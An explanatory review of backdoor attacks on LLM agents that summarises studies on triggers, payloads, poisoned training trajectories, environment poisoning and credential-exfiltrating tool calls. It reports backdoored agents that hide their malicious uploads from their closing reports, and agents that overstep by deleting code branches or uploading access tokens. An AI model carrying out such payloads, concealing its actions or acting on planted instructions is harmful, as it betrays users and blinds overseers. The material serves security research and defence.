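# Backdoors in LLM agents and the trustworthiness of deployed agents

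## What LLM agents and backdoors are, and what a deployer relies on

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so that software carries out the actions the model writes, such as searching a website, editing a file, sending an email or paying a bill. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in an agent and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, while the agent otherwise works as it should. Backdoors are a problem of trust as well as security because the person or firm that puts the agent to work (the deployer) mostly sees this normal behaviour and has to guess from it how the agent will act in untested situations.

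### The agent loop

"Agent" has no settled definition. A workable one comes from *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which NIST, the US standards institute, asked developers, deployers and security researchers for advice. It defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

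Suppose someone asks an agent to buy black sneakers in size 10 for under 80 dollars. The software places this request in the model's context (the text that the model reads before it writes anything), along with a list of tools for searching, opening product pages and placing orders. The model first writes a short piece of reasoning, called the thought, such as a plan to search for black sneakers and check sizes afterwards. Then it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The software runs the search and adds the results, called the observation, to the context. The model runs again on this longer context, writes that the third pair looks right, and calls the tool that opens the product page. Size 10 is sold out, so the model decides to go back to the results. This loop continues until the agent has placed an order and written the user a closing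 message. The full sequence of thoughts, actions (such as tool calls) and observations is called the trajectory.

Yao and colleagues described this cycle in *ReAct* (2022), and developers still use it to describe their agents. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, notes an advantage of the cycle: when an observation contradicts what the model expected, the model can account for it in the next thought and change the agent's plan without human intervention. This also means that text from a stranger's web page can change what the agent does next.

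In an LLM agent, the model only takes in and produces text, and the surrounding software acts on that text. In *ReAct*, a thought doesn't affect the outside world, so it returns no observation. Only actions have effects, and the software carries them out. For example, the model has no bank card or network connection, so it writes a request to place an order, and a program that has the card places it. The software can therefore refuse the request. The agent's closing message is also text from the model, and nothing in the loop forces it to match the tool calls that the software has executed.

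An attacker can plant a backdoor in the model's weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) or in material around the model. That material includes the agent's stored memory and installed skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what the agent can do.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in computer vision models, then in models that process text. The definition has changed little. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but harmfully when an input meets some condition. That condition is called the trigger, and the harmful action is called the payload.

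Two experiments show how much triggers and payloads can differ between agents. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built a shopping agent much like the one above. The trigger was a request for sneakers, and the payload made the agent search for and buy only Adidas, whatever else was on sale. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents for software work that behaved correctly until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents still made the correct tool call but also made a second one that sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

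The first payload leaves the user with a slightly worse pair of shoes, while with the second a company could lose its servers. In both cases the agent does something routine, such as searching or transferring files. The triggers, a request for sneakers and a change of year, also occur in ordinary use, so nobody has to type a secret password.

### Two measures of success

Experiments on backdoors mainly report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The task success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes as the user wanted. An attacker needs both to be high, because people will soon stop using an agent that fails at its tasks.

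Neither number means much without a comparison. In one version of the shopping experiment, Yang and colleagues moved the trigger from the user's request to the search results, so that the backdoored agent was supposed to buy Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared there. A clean agent did so in 9 percent of the test cases, presumably because Adidas is sometimes the sensible choice. An attack success rate of 9 percent on that test would therefore be no evidence that the backdoor worked.

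The task success rate can also mislead, because an agent can complete a task badly. When Yang and colleagues gave the agent 50 poisoned examples (training examples that an attacker has made or altered to teach the backdoor) with the trigger in the request, the attack success rate on requests for sneakers rose from 0 to 100 percent. The share of those requests that the agent completed also rose, from 86 to 94 percent, so a deployer who counted completed orders would have rated the backdoored agent above the clean one. But the score for how well the purchase fitted the request fell from about 65 to 48.

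Pallakonda and colleagues used a narrower measure, which was whether the agent made the tool call that the user's request needed. On ordinary requests, the larger of their two backdoored models did so 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent for a model given the same training without the poisoned half. On triggered requests, the attack succeeded 99.7 percent of the time. They also found misfires, cases in which the payload runs without the trigger, in 0.6 percent of ordinary requests. The misfire rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a backdoor that misfires often will be exposed in normal use, and a defender can still hope to catch a misfire without knowing the trigger.

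### What a backdoor is not

Agents do harmful things for several reasons, and people tend to lump them together.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who looks for a wording that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The user of a backdoored model is usually the victim, and may set off the payload with an innocent request.

Prompt injection is easier to mistake for a backdoor. The attack comes through content that the agent reads while it works. For example, the sneaker shop's product page might contain a line telling AI systems to order three pairs, and the agent might obey as if its user had asked. The model has mistaken data for an instruction, but no one has tampered with its weights. Removing the page stops this attack, whereas a backdoor in the weights stays with the model whichever shop it visits.

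The hard case is a backdoor whose trigger arrives in an observation, like the Adidas sneakers in the search results. From outside it looks the same as an injection, since content comes in and the agent misbehaves. But the search results contain no instruction. A clean model could read the very same page and carry on as usual, so running a second, unrelated model on the same content is a rough way to tell the two apart. (Rough, because a well-made model may also resist an injection that a weaker one obeys.)

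*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and sorts 284 distinct attacks by mechanism. It puts prompt injection and backdoors in separate classes, and counts an attack as a backdoor when a trigger activates something the attacker implanted beforehand, even if the result is an ordinary-looking tool call. Delay doesn't reliably distinguish the two classes. In the attacks reviewed, malicious content is often inserted at one time and place and takes effect at another, and this holds for poisoned memories and installed skills as much as for trained-in behaviour.

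NIST's notice divides the risks differently, into three groups: adversarial attacks (prompt injection and training-data poisoning), models with intentionally placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that still cause harm. The first two groups overlap, since poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor. The third is more useful to keep in mind, because an agent can overstep without any attacker being involved.

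The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents were overeager. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases in which agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live production database. These cases did not involve backdoors, but they are evidence of how much an agent can do with its ordinary access. An overeager agent is still working towards the user's goal, or what it took to be that goal, whereas a backdoor's payload serves somebody else.

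In the same document, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The list doesn't include planted backdoors, which may be reasonable for a company that trains the model it ships. Someone who gets an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify) from a stranger would have to add backdoors as a fifth reason.

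### What an agent can reach, and who is watching

A person has to read and act on a backdoored chatbot's harmful answer, whereas a backdoored agent can take harmful actions itself. An agent needs a shop account and a means of payment to buy sneakers, and it needs access to the code, and often to the machine that runs it, to repair a program. The software executes the agent's tool calls with these credentials, so a malicious call has the user's own authority. A file deleted this way may be restored from a backup, but a call that sends a password to an attacker cannot be undone.

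Large firms are quickly giving agents this kind of access. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenues of at least a billion dollars, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning that it had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. CISA (2026), the US cyber defence agency, describes agents as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments".

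PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and commerce, found that 89 percent of large US companies use agentic AI in some form, but only 20 percent would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Most would restrict them to reading company directories. This caution seems to be partly about security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's notice that agents bring new kinds of threat and that worry about these threats holds back adoption.

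What happens once an agent is running is another matter, and here the best evidence comes from records of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about a million tool calls by customers' agents and on sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Newer users switch this off entirely in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session people do so in more than 40 percent. Those who leave the prompts on may not be reading them very closely either, since users accept 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's account of its auto mode. (Most of the requests are presumably fine, so a high rate of acceptance is no proof of carelessness. Anthropic does say that people stop paying attention.)

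More reassuringly, experienced users in the same data interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is probably the better kind of oversight for an agent that is going about a task the wrong way, but it helps less against a backdoor. A user can interrupt a long, misguided rewrite of a program halfway through, but a backdoored agent can send off a credential in a single tool call before anyone reacts.

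Across the million calls, 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on highly complex ones. The 0.8 percent, or roughly 8,000 calls, describes agents that were mostly doing what their users asked. An attacker chooses the payload, and will choose an irreversible action if that does the most damage. The figures also cover only one company's models, and Claude itself classified the calls without seeing any later review by customers.

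### What people go on when they trust an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" to maintain confidence in the agents they use. Few deployers could learn much from a model's billions of weights, and most never see its training data. In practice they rely on benchmark scores, the reputation of the source, the agent's own report of what it did, and review of its actions.

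A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. A high score is decent evidence that the agent can do similar tasks, but it cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the benchmark, because a backdoor by definition affects behavior only when its trigger is present. A benchmark without the trigger can estimate the task success rate but not the attack success rate, however many tasks it has.

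Reputation covers the developer's name, the number of downloads, and a record of reliable use. It is most useful when the party with the good name also controlled the training and would suffer if someone found a backdoor. This is often not the case with open-weight models, because someone else can fine-tune a well-known laboratory's model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) and upload the result. Deployers may then trust the new version because of the laboratory's name, even though the laboratory had no part in the fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues note that such versions collect thousands of downloads with little scrutiny beyond benchmark scores. A download count mostly shows that other people made the same decision on the same evidence. A deployer's own good experience is better evidence, but it too is a sample of untriggered behaviour. If the trigger is a date, two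 hundred days of good behaviour before it are very little evidence of how the agent will behave once that date arrives.

The agent's report is the closing message that tells the user what it has done. People rely on it because trajectories are long and dull and the message is short. This is reasonable with a clean model. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave an unmodified model a context in which the credential upload had already happened, it mentioned the upload in over 90 percent of its replies. Their backdoored models never mentioned it at the standard setting. The poisoned examples had paired the malicious call with a reply that described only the legitimate work, so the models learned to leave the upload out of their reports as well as to carry it out.

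The last of the four things a deployer relies on is review of the agent's actions, by a person or another program, either before the software executes them or afterwards from a log. It is the only one of the four that directly examines the actions that cause harm. It is also the one that people give up as they grow used to an agent. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who start by checking each tool call and, after enough correct results, approve everything automatically and read the summary instead. A reviewer also has to be able to recognise a bad call on sight. An upload of credentials to an unknown address should stand out, but a search for Adidas sneakers for a customer who asked for sneakers would not. Someone might have to compare many purchases to notice that the agent never bought another brand.

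## How a backdoor in an agent differs from one in a single model

A model that only answers prompts turns one text into another, so an attacker who plants a backdoor in it has two choices to make, what in the input will act as the trigger and how the output will change. For example, in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, and used a harmless sentence about a trip to the cinema as the backdoor's trigger. When they added the sentence to reviews that deserved the other label, the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted 96 percent of the time. On ordinary reviews it was right 93.4 percent of the time, practically the same as a clean classifier.

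This classifier reads a review and outputs a label, so someone who has both has seen all of its input and output. An agent, by contrast, produces many outputs before its final answer, and the user reads few of them. It also takes in new text at every step, most of which the user didn't write.

### A formula for the agent loop

Wenkai Yang, the first author of the film-review paper, also led the 2024 study of shopping agents, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the later paper, Yang and colleagues describe each step of an agent like this:

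$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, and $i$ is the step number, from 1 to $N$. The symbol $ta_i$ combines the thought and action of step $i$, because an action usually follows directly from the thought before it. $O$ is the environment, such as a shop's website, which receives the action and returns the observation $o_i$. The subscript $<i$ means "from all earlier steps". The model's weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution of a model with those weights over its possible next thoughts and actions. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and the vertical bar means "given".

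At each step, the model samples a thought and an action from a distribution that depends on the request and everything that has happened so far. At step 1, it has only the request. At step $N$, it writes its last thought and the final answer.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability that the model produces a particular trajectory, given what the environment returns. An attacker wants the trajectories that contain the payload to become likely, which Yang and colleagues write as:

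$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q^*,\, ta^*) \sim D^*}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(ta_i^* \mid q^*, ta_{<i}^*, o_{<i}^*)\right]$$

$D^*$ is the attacker's collection of poisoned trajectories, and a star marks anything that belongs to a poisoned trajectory. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection, $\prod$ is the product over all the steps, and $\max_\theta$ means that training adjusts the weights to make this average as large as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning does much the same with clean trajectories. The attacker trains on a mixture of poisoned and clean trajectories so that the agent also learns to behave well when the trigger is absent.

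The environment $O$ does not depend on the model's parameters $\theta$, so training the model cannot change what a website returns for a given query. If the search results change after the payload begins, it is because the agent searched for something different.

If $N$ is 1, the product has one factor, $\pi_\theta(ta_1 \mid q)$. This is the single-model case, with the trigger in $q$ and the payload in the answer. If $N$ is larger, the attacker can also place the trigger in an observation, and the payload can change any step, even without changing the final answer. Yang and colleagues derive three attacks from these options, which they call Query-Attack, Observation-Attack and Thought-Attack.

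### One request for sneakers, handled three ways

Suppose a user asks for black sneakers. A clean agent searches for them and gets a page with several brands, including Adidas. It compares colour, size and price, opens the pair that best matches the request and buys it.

In a Query-Attack, the trigger is the word "sneakers" in the user's request $q$. In its first thought, the agent decides to look for Adidas, and it then adds the brand to its search. The results are real but contain only Adidas products, so the agent will buy the attacker's chosen brand however carefully it compares them. Someone reading the trajectory would find the oddity in the first search, which includes a brand the user never mentioned.

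In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in the results of the first search, $o_1$, rather than in the user's request. The agent makes the same first search as a clean agent, but when Adidas sneakers appear in the results, it picks them without considering whether another pair would suit the user better. This leaves much less evidence in the trajectory, because the agent never adds a brand to its search and the only sign is the missing comparison.

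A trigger in the request doesn't have to take effect at once. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete one file from a folder. The agent opens the folder and lists its contents as usual, and only then deletes everything in it. An Observation-Attack always starts with at least one normal step, because the agent has to act before it can observe anything.

Both sneaker attacks change what the user gets. In a Thought-Attack, the final answer $ta_N$ stays correct and the attacker changes only the steps that lead to it. Yang and colleagues' example is an agent with three translation tools that do the same job. The backdoored agent always calls the tool the attacker picked, and the user receives a good translation. But whoever runs that tool can read every text the agent sends for translation, and checking the translation will not reveal this.

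These names don't cover every combination. Thought-Attack describes where the harm appears, while the other two names describe where the trigger is, so an attack can have its trigger in an observation and still produce a correct final answer. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such attacks against coding agents, with the trigger in the result of a tool call. In some versions, the agent made the malicious call alongside its normal work and then finished the job. In another, the payload deleted the files the agent was working on, which ended the task and would be hard for any user to miss.

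### What the first experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested the three forms on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. These models were small even in 2024 and are far behind current ones. The shopping experiments used a public training set of 1,866 trajectories covering six kinds of task, 351 of them from online shopping. They added up to 50 poisoned trajectories, at most 12.5 percent of the shopping data and 2.6 percent of the whole set. They then gave the agent 100 requests for sneakers and counted how often it followed the attacker's plan.

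| Poisoned examples | Success, trigger in the request (%) | Success, trigger in an observation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 73 | 49 |
| 30 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 78 |

When the trigger was in the request, five poisoned examples were enough to make the agent do what the attacker wanted on more than a third of requests. The observation column starts at the clean agent's 9 percent and rises unevenly, barely changing between 10 and 30 examples and then jumping. Each figure comes from one trained model and 100 requests, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

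The observation trigger also left the shopper worse off. The backdoored agent completed 89 percent of the sneaker requests, slightly more than the clean agent's 86 percent, but the score for how well the purchase fitted the request fell from about 64 to 40.

Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent learns a trigger less easily when it is in an observation than when it is in a request. Their set-up suggests some reasons. A request is short, and its trigger is present from the first step, when one change to the search determines most of what follows. The brand name in an observation is a small part of a long page of products. It also appears at the step where every clean shopping example trains the model to compare products, so the poisoned examples have to counteract that training. When the researchers widened the trigger from sneakers to shirts, boots and other clothing, success fell to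 68 percent for requests and 61 percent for observations. They also attribute this drop to clean examples, because some showed similar requests ending with other brands.

The observation trigger did interfere less with the agent's other work, which is an advantage for the attacker. On questions about a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), the clean agent scored 18.0, the agent with the observation trigger 17.6 and the agent with the request trigger 12.2. Yang and colleagues think this is because an agent that has learned to alter its first thought may start other tasks differently too. The gap was much smaller on some other tasks.

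For the translation test, the researchers used 80 training examples and varied how many called the attacker's chosen tool. The higher that share, the more often the agent called the tool in 100 new translation tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as before. They separately counted tasks in which the agent used only this tool and tasks in which it used the tool at least once, because one call is enough to eavesdrop. The clean agent had no training examples that called the tool. An agent trained on equal numbers of examples for each of the three tools would presumably have called it fairly often without any attack, so the comparison overstates the effect somewhat.

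The translation case also makes it harder to say what counts as a poisoned example. Each of those 80 trajectories can show a legitimate tool translating correctly, and the attack consists only of leaving out other tools. A developer who prefers one supplier's tool might produce the same dataset without meaning any harm.

### Whether a trigger in the environment is harder to learn

Another early experiment gives reason to doubt that attacks with triggers in observations are generally difficult. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) attacked three open-weight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks: operating a Linux computer, navigating websites and shopping. They used at most 500 training examples, half of them poisoned. The attack succeeded at least 85 percent of the time for every model and task, and the payload never appeared without the trigger.

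Wang and colleagues distinguish active from passive attacks. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into someone else's deployed agent. In a passive attack, the attacker cannot access the agent, so they leave the trigger somewhere the agent may look, such as in an invisible button on a web page or a particular product in a shop. They used the active attack on the computer-operating agent and passive attacks on the other two agents.

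The passive attacks, whose triggers are in the environment, succeeded 91 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 100 percent for the active attack, so triggers in the environment are not always harder to learn. The researchers also lowered the poisoned share of the training data to a fifth for one of the models. With one of their two fine-tuning methods, the active attack fell to 35 percent while the passive attacks stayed at 86 and 91 percent. With the other method, all of the attacks stayed at 100 percent.

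The two papers are compatible if what matters is how much the trigger stands out and how much of the data is poisoned. A planted button or product serves only as a trigger, whereas Adidas is a brand that a clean agent regularly encounters and often has good reason to pass over. Wang and colleagues also poisoned a much larger share of the data, but their tests were small. They kept a tenth of each task's data for testing, which leaves roughly 35 shopping cases, since they drew on the same public training set as Yang and colleagues. That is too few for a difference of a few points to be meaningful.

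More recently, Syros and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on two small open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family, which reason at length before acting. They put the triggers in tool results. After training, one of their attacks succeeded in 96.2 percent of triggered cases with the smaller model and 83.8 percent with the larger. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in 5 percent of cases in one of their main test conditions and never in the others.

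On tasks that resembled the training data, the attack succeeded at least 86 percent of the time. On five open-source code projects that the model had not trained on, the average success rate was between 33 and 63 percent at the lower of two levels of poisoning, and between 84 and 95 percent at the higher. The experiments from 2024 tested agents on tasks much like those in their training data, so their success rates may well overstate how often an attack would work on an agent in an unfamiliar shop or on someone else's server.

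Syros and colleagues conclude that backdooring a coding agent takes a more complex attack than backdooring a chat model. Planting the backdoor made their models worse at programming, and they needed a second stage of training to repair most of the damage. The product in the formula roughly shows why long tasks are difficult. If a model gives each step a probability of 0.9, it follows the whole path about 66 percent of the time over four steps and 12 percent over twenty. An attacker who needs only one bad tool call has better odds, but the agent must still handle the other steps competently to be worth using.

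### Ordinary users as unwitting triggers

Yang and colleagues also argue that backdoors in agents can do wider harm to society. In their account, only the attacker knows the trigger of a traditional backdoor, so the attacker sets it off, mainly to hurt whoever deployed the model. The trigger in an agent can be a common phrase or goal, such as buying sneakers. Thousands of people then activate the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker profits each time.

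The mechanism is real, but it doesn't require an agent. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) made nearly the same argument about a chat model a year earlier, and Yang and colleagues cite it. The trigger was a topic of conversation. With 52 poisoned examples, a thousandth of the training data, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0 to 40 percent. With ten times as many examples and OpenAI as the topic, it rose from 6 to 72 percent. Ratings of the model's answers to general requests hardly changed. Yan and colleagues point out that such an attack reaches well-meaning users, who greatly outnumber people trying to abuse a model.

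Yan and colleagues say that they use the word "backdoor" loosely and that "targeted poisoning" would be more exact, since the trigger is a whole topic rather than a fixed pattern. An agent that reacts to any request for sneakers is also triggered by a topic, so if it has a backdoor, the chat model does too.

Agent backdoors do not always depend on ordinary users to trigger them. In the active attacks in *BadAgent*, the attacker types a concealed trigger into a deployed agent, as Yang and colleagues describe for traditional backdoors. An attacker can therefore use either a common or a secret trigger against both kinds of system, and will choose based on who the victim is.

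Common triggers also make a backdoor more likely to be noticed, because more people set it off. The argument about social harm leaves this out. Suppose, for illustration, that one victim in a thousand notices something wrong and reports it. A backdoor that fires ten times then has a 99 percent chance of producing no report, while one that fires ten thousand times will almost certainly produce several.

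The film-review experiment from 2021 shows another way a common trigger can be exposed. When reviews contained only part of the trigger sentence, such as a remark about having seen the film with friends, the classifier still gave the attacker's label in up to 94 percent of cases. A clean classifier made that error about 6 or 7 percent of the time. People often write such remarks in reviews, so they would keep setting off the backdoor by accident. A rare word avoids this problem but looks odd in a sentence. The researchers deleted the words of a review one at a time and used a language model to score how natural the remaining text was. Deleting the rare trigger word made one of the biggest differences, so a deployer could filter such words out.

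The shopping agent misfired much less. On 200 shopping requests that didn't mention sneakers, the agents with the request trigger bought Adidas once or twice, and every time the request was for shoes. But testers could also discover the purchases the attacker intended, because a common trigger is likely to turn up in somebody's test. A shopping benchmark with enough sneaker requests would have shown that the purchases matched the requests less well, even if nobody was looking for a backdoor.

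How soon people notice a backdoor probably depends more on its payload than on its trigger. An agent that emptied a folder whenever a user asked it to delete a file would not stay in use for long, but a customer whose agent buys a decent pair of Adidas sneakers has no reason to complain. Yan and colleagues likewise found the bias in the chat model's answers hard to recognise without consulting outside sources. The combination to worry about is a common trigger with a mild payload, which works in either kind of system. It is more profitable in an agent, because the attacker earns money directly from each purchase and doesn't have to wait for an opinion to change someone's behaviour.

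A rare trigger may be safer for an attacker to use against an agent than against a single model. A strange word stands out in a film review, but an agent that reads code, logs and web pages encounters strange strings constantly. A filter that removed every unusual word from a programmer's files would make the agent useless. Attackers on agents may therefore have less need for common triggers, though this is an inference from the kind of text that agents read, and the 2021 experiment didn't test it.

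### Differences of kind and of degree

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, so an attacker can tamper with their reasoning even when they have no tools. Yang and colleagues considered the Thought-Attack an entirely new form of backdoor that was unlikely to occur in a traditional model, which was reasonable when most models went straight to the answer. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a reasoning model add needless checks while its final answer stays correct. In *BadThink* (2025), a short trigger attached to a maths problem made the reasoning more than twice the clean model's typical length in 94 percent of samples.

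So backdoors that change the path but leave the answer correct are no longer unique to agents, and the difference here is now one of degree. The damage still differs, since padded reasoning wastes the victim's time and computing power, whereas the translation agent sends a private text to a stranger. A few bad words are also easy to miss in a long trajectory. When Yang and colleagues tried a detector designed for text classifiers on their agents, it missed more than four in five of the triggered runs.

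Agents and single models differ less clearly in where the trigger comes from. People paste web pages and documents into chat models, so a single model can also receive a trigger that its user didn't write. But the user chose that page, whereas an agent chooses what to open next, often based on what it has just read. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a backdoor that needs several triggers in a fixed order. The agent meets an initial trigger, and the later ones come from the environment as it works, so the attacker can steer it away from its task over several steps. The paper reports near-perfect success and almost no false triggers. A model that answers only once has no later steps in which to meet the second trigger. A long conversation is closer to the agent's situation, but a person supplies each new input. Agents also carry text forward from step to step, and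 *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that triggers planted in memory or tool results often persist through later steps.

The clearest difference in kind is that an agent takes actions. Wang and colleagues describe earlier attacks on language models as attacks on content, in which the harm lies in what the text means. An agent's output may look harmless as text and do damage only when software acts on it. The two kinds of attack can be very similar when the output is code. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, a backdoored chat model added a line chosen by the attacker to the Python programs it wrote. That line does nothing until someone runs the program, and a coding agent runs programs itself.

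This difference comes from the software around the model more than from the model itself. In a chat window with no tools, the same backdoored weights could only print the malicious request. An agent's backdoor can fail in a way that a chat model's cannot, because the model may react to the trigger but get the tool call wrong. In one of Syros and colleagues' tests, the model produced the malicious call in 41 percent of triggered cases, but the call did what the attacker wanted in only 33 percent.

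How often a backdoor fires also depends on the software the model runs in. Syros and colleagues planted a backdoor in two models using trajectories recorded in Claude Code, then ran the models in other coding tools. The attack succeeded 97 and 91 percent of the time in Claude Code, 74 and 77 percent in the open-source tool Pi, and 37 and 63 percent in OpenAI's Codex, where the model has to write its commands in a different form.

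An attacker can exploit this dependence. In a further experiment, the researchers tied the backdoor to a tool that Claude Code offers and Pi does not. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of triggered cases with the smaller model and 95 percent with the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed that tool or ran the models in Pi. A company that tested such a model in Pi and then deployed it in Claude Code would not have seen the attack succeed, even if its tests had included the trigger. Its only clue would have been that the larger model made the malicious call in 2 percent of the cases in Pi that had no trigger.

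## How a backdoor gets into an agent's model

Companies that build agents usually start from a base model that someone else has trained, collect trajectories of an agent doing the right kind of work, and fine-tune the model on them. If they publish the result, other people may compress it, merge it with other models or fine-tune it again, and then upload their own versions. An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these steps, but needs to control something different at each.

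In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of attacker. The first supplies poisoned trajectories, the second publishes a backdoored base model, and the third controls a web page or tool that an agent uses while its developer records training data. In almost every test, the backdoor was designed to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server through a tool call.

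All three attackers need to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions its software accepts, because the software rejects a payload that has the wrong format. This is easy to learn because agent frameworks publish their formats. The attackers need to know very little about the victim's training run.

### The base model

A base model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. To poison this stage, an attacker has to control some of the documents the developer collects.

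Souly and colleagues (2025) measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. According to Anthropic, they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random words and symbols, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues summarise the result as showing that about 250 documents were enough at every size.

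An agent's backdoor has to produce a well-formed tool call at the right moment, which is harder to learn than writing gibberish, but it seems possible. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues from the same year, in which poisoned pretraining data gave agents a command-running backdoor that survived later clean training.

An attacker can also publish a complete base model with the backdoor already inside. This attacker controls all of the training and can poison as much of the data as they like. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for one such model and a quarter for another. The attacker cannot control what the next developer does with the model, but the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples. Getting anyone to use the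 model is probably harder, because a developer can often download a base model directly from a well-known laboratory.

### Poisoned trajectories

Paying people to demonstrate tasks is expensive, so developers increasingly have a powerful model, the teacher, do the tasks and then fine-tune a cheaper model, the student, on the teacher's trajectories. They can also get trajectories from vendors or public collections. An attacker who poses as a supplier needs to control only a small part of the data to plant a backdoor.

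Boisvert and colleagues tried this on two benchmarks. In tau-Bench, an agent uses a company's tools to help a simulated customer, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. For tau-Bench, the researchers started with 4,000 clean examples from successful retail tasks. They added poisoned examples in which a trigger appeared during a normal tool call and the agent called the malicious tool immediately afterwards. For WebArena, they started with 45,000 recorded steps and copied some of them. In the copies, they hid a trigger in the page's underlying text, where the agent would read it but a person looking at the page would not see it, and replaced the agent's action with a call that leaked the user's goal.

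The attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned examples in the tau-Bench data, but it succeeded 1 percent of the time with 80 and 97 percent of the time with 100. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that produced any success, and 454 produced a success rate of 99 percent. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data.

The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of trigger. When 5 percent of the web data was poisoned, a natural-language trigger worked 98 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a trigger of the same length made of random identifiers. Raising the poisoned share to 25 percent brought the random trigger up to 59 percent, but the agent's task success rate fell from about 22 to 11 percent. Random strings may be easy to hide in the code and logs that agents read, but an attacker who uses one needs more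 poisoned data and ends up with an agent that is worse at its tasks.

The payload also has to suit the task. In one test, the payload took the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data. The attack succeeded 69 percent of the time, but the agent completed only 5 percent of its tasks because the payload had led it away from them. A payload that leaks data through an extra call lets the agent finish its task.

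### Poisoning the environment

A supplier of poisoned trajectories has to get files into the developer's dataset. Boisvert and colleagues' most original contribution is environment poisoning, an attack that doesn't require this.

1. The attacker puts text on a web page or in the output of a tool that they control. The text tells any agent that reads it to do something harmful, such as sending the user's details to a server.
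2. A developer's teacher agent visits the page or calls the tool while generating training data. It reads the text and sometimes obeys. This is an ordinary prompt injection, and it may do no harm at the time, because the teacher is working on practice tasks without a real user.
3. The developer's software records the trajectory, including the attacker's text and the malicious call. If the teacher also did its task properly, the trajectory looks like a good example and passes quality checks.
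4. The developer fine-tunes the student on the collected trajectories. The student learns to make the malicious call when it reads that text.
5. After deployment, the student meets the same text again, perhaps on the same page, and makes the call with a real user's data.

The attacker needs to control content that the teacher will read during data collection and that the finished agent will also come across. A shop or a software supplier could meet both conditions by running a website or tool that agents often use. The attacker never touches the dataset, weights or training run.

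For tau-Bench, the researchers gave the teacher a tool that appeared to log actions for compliance, and put the malicious instruction in the tool's output. This produced 200 poisoned examples among 4,000.

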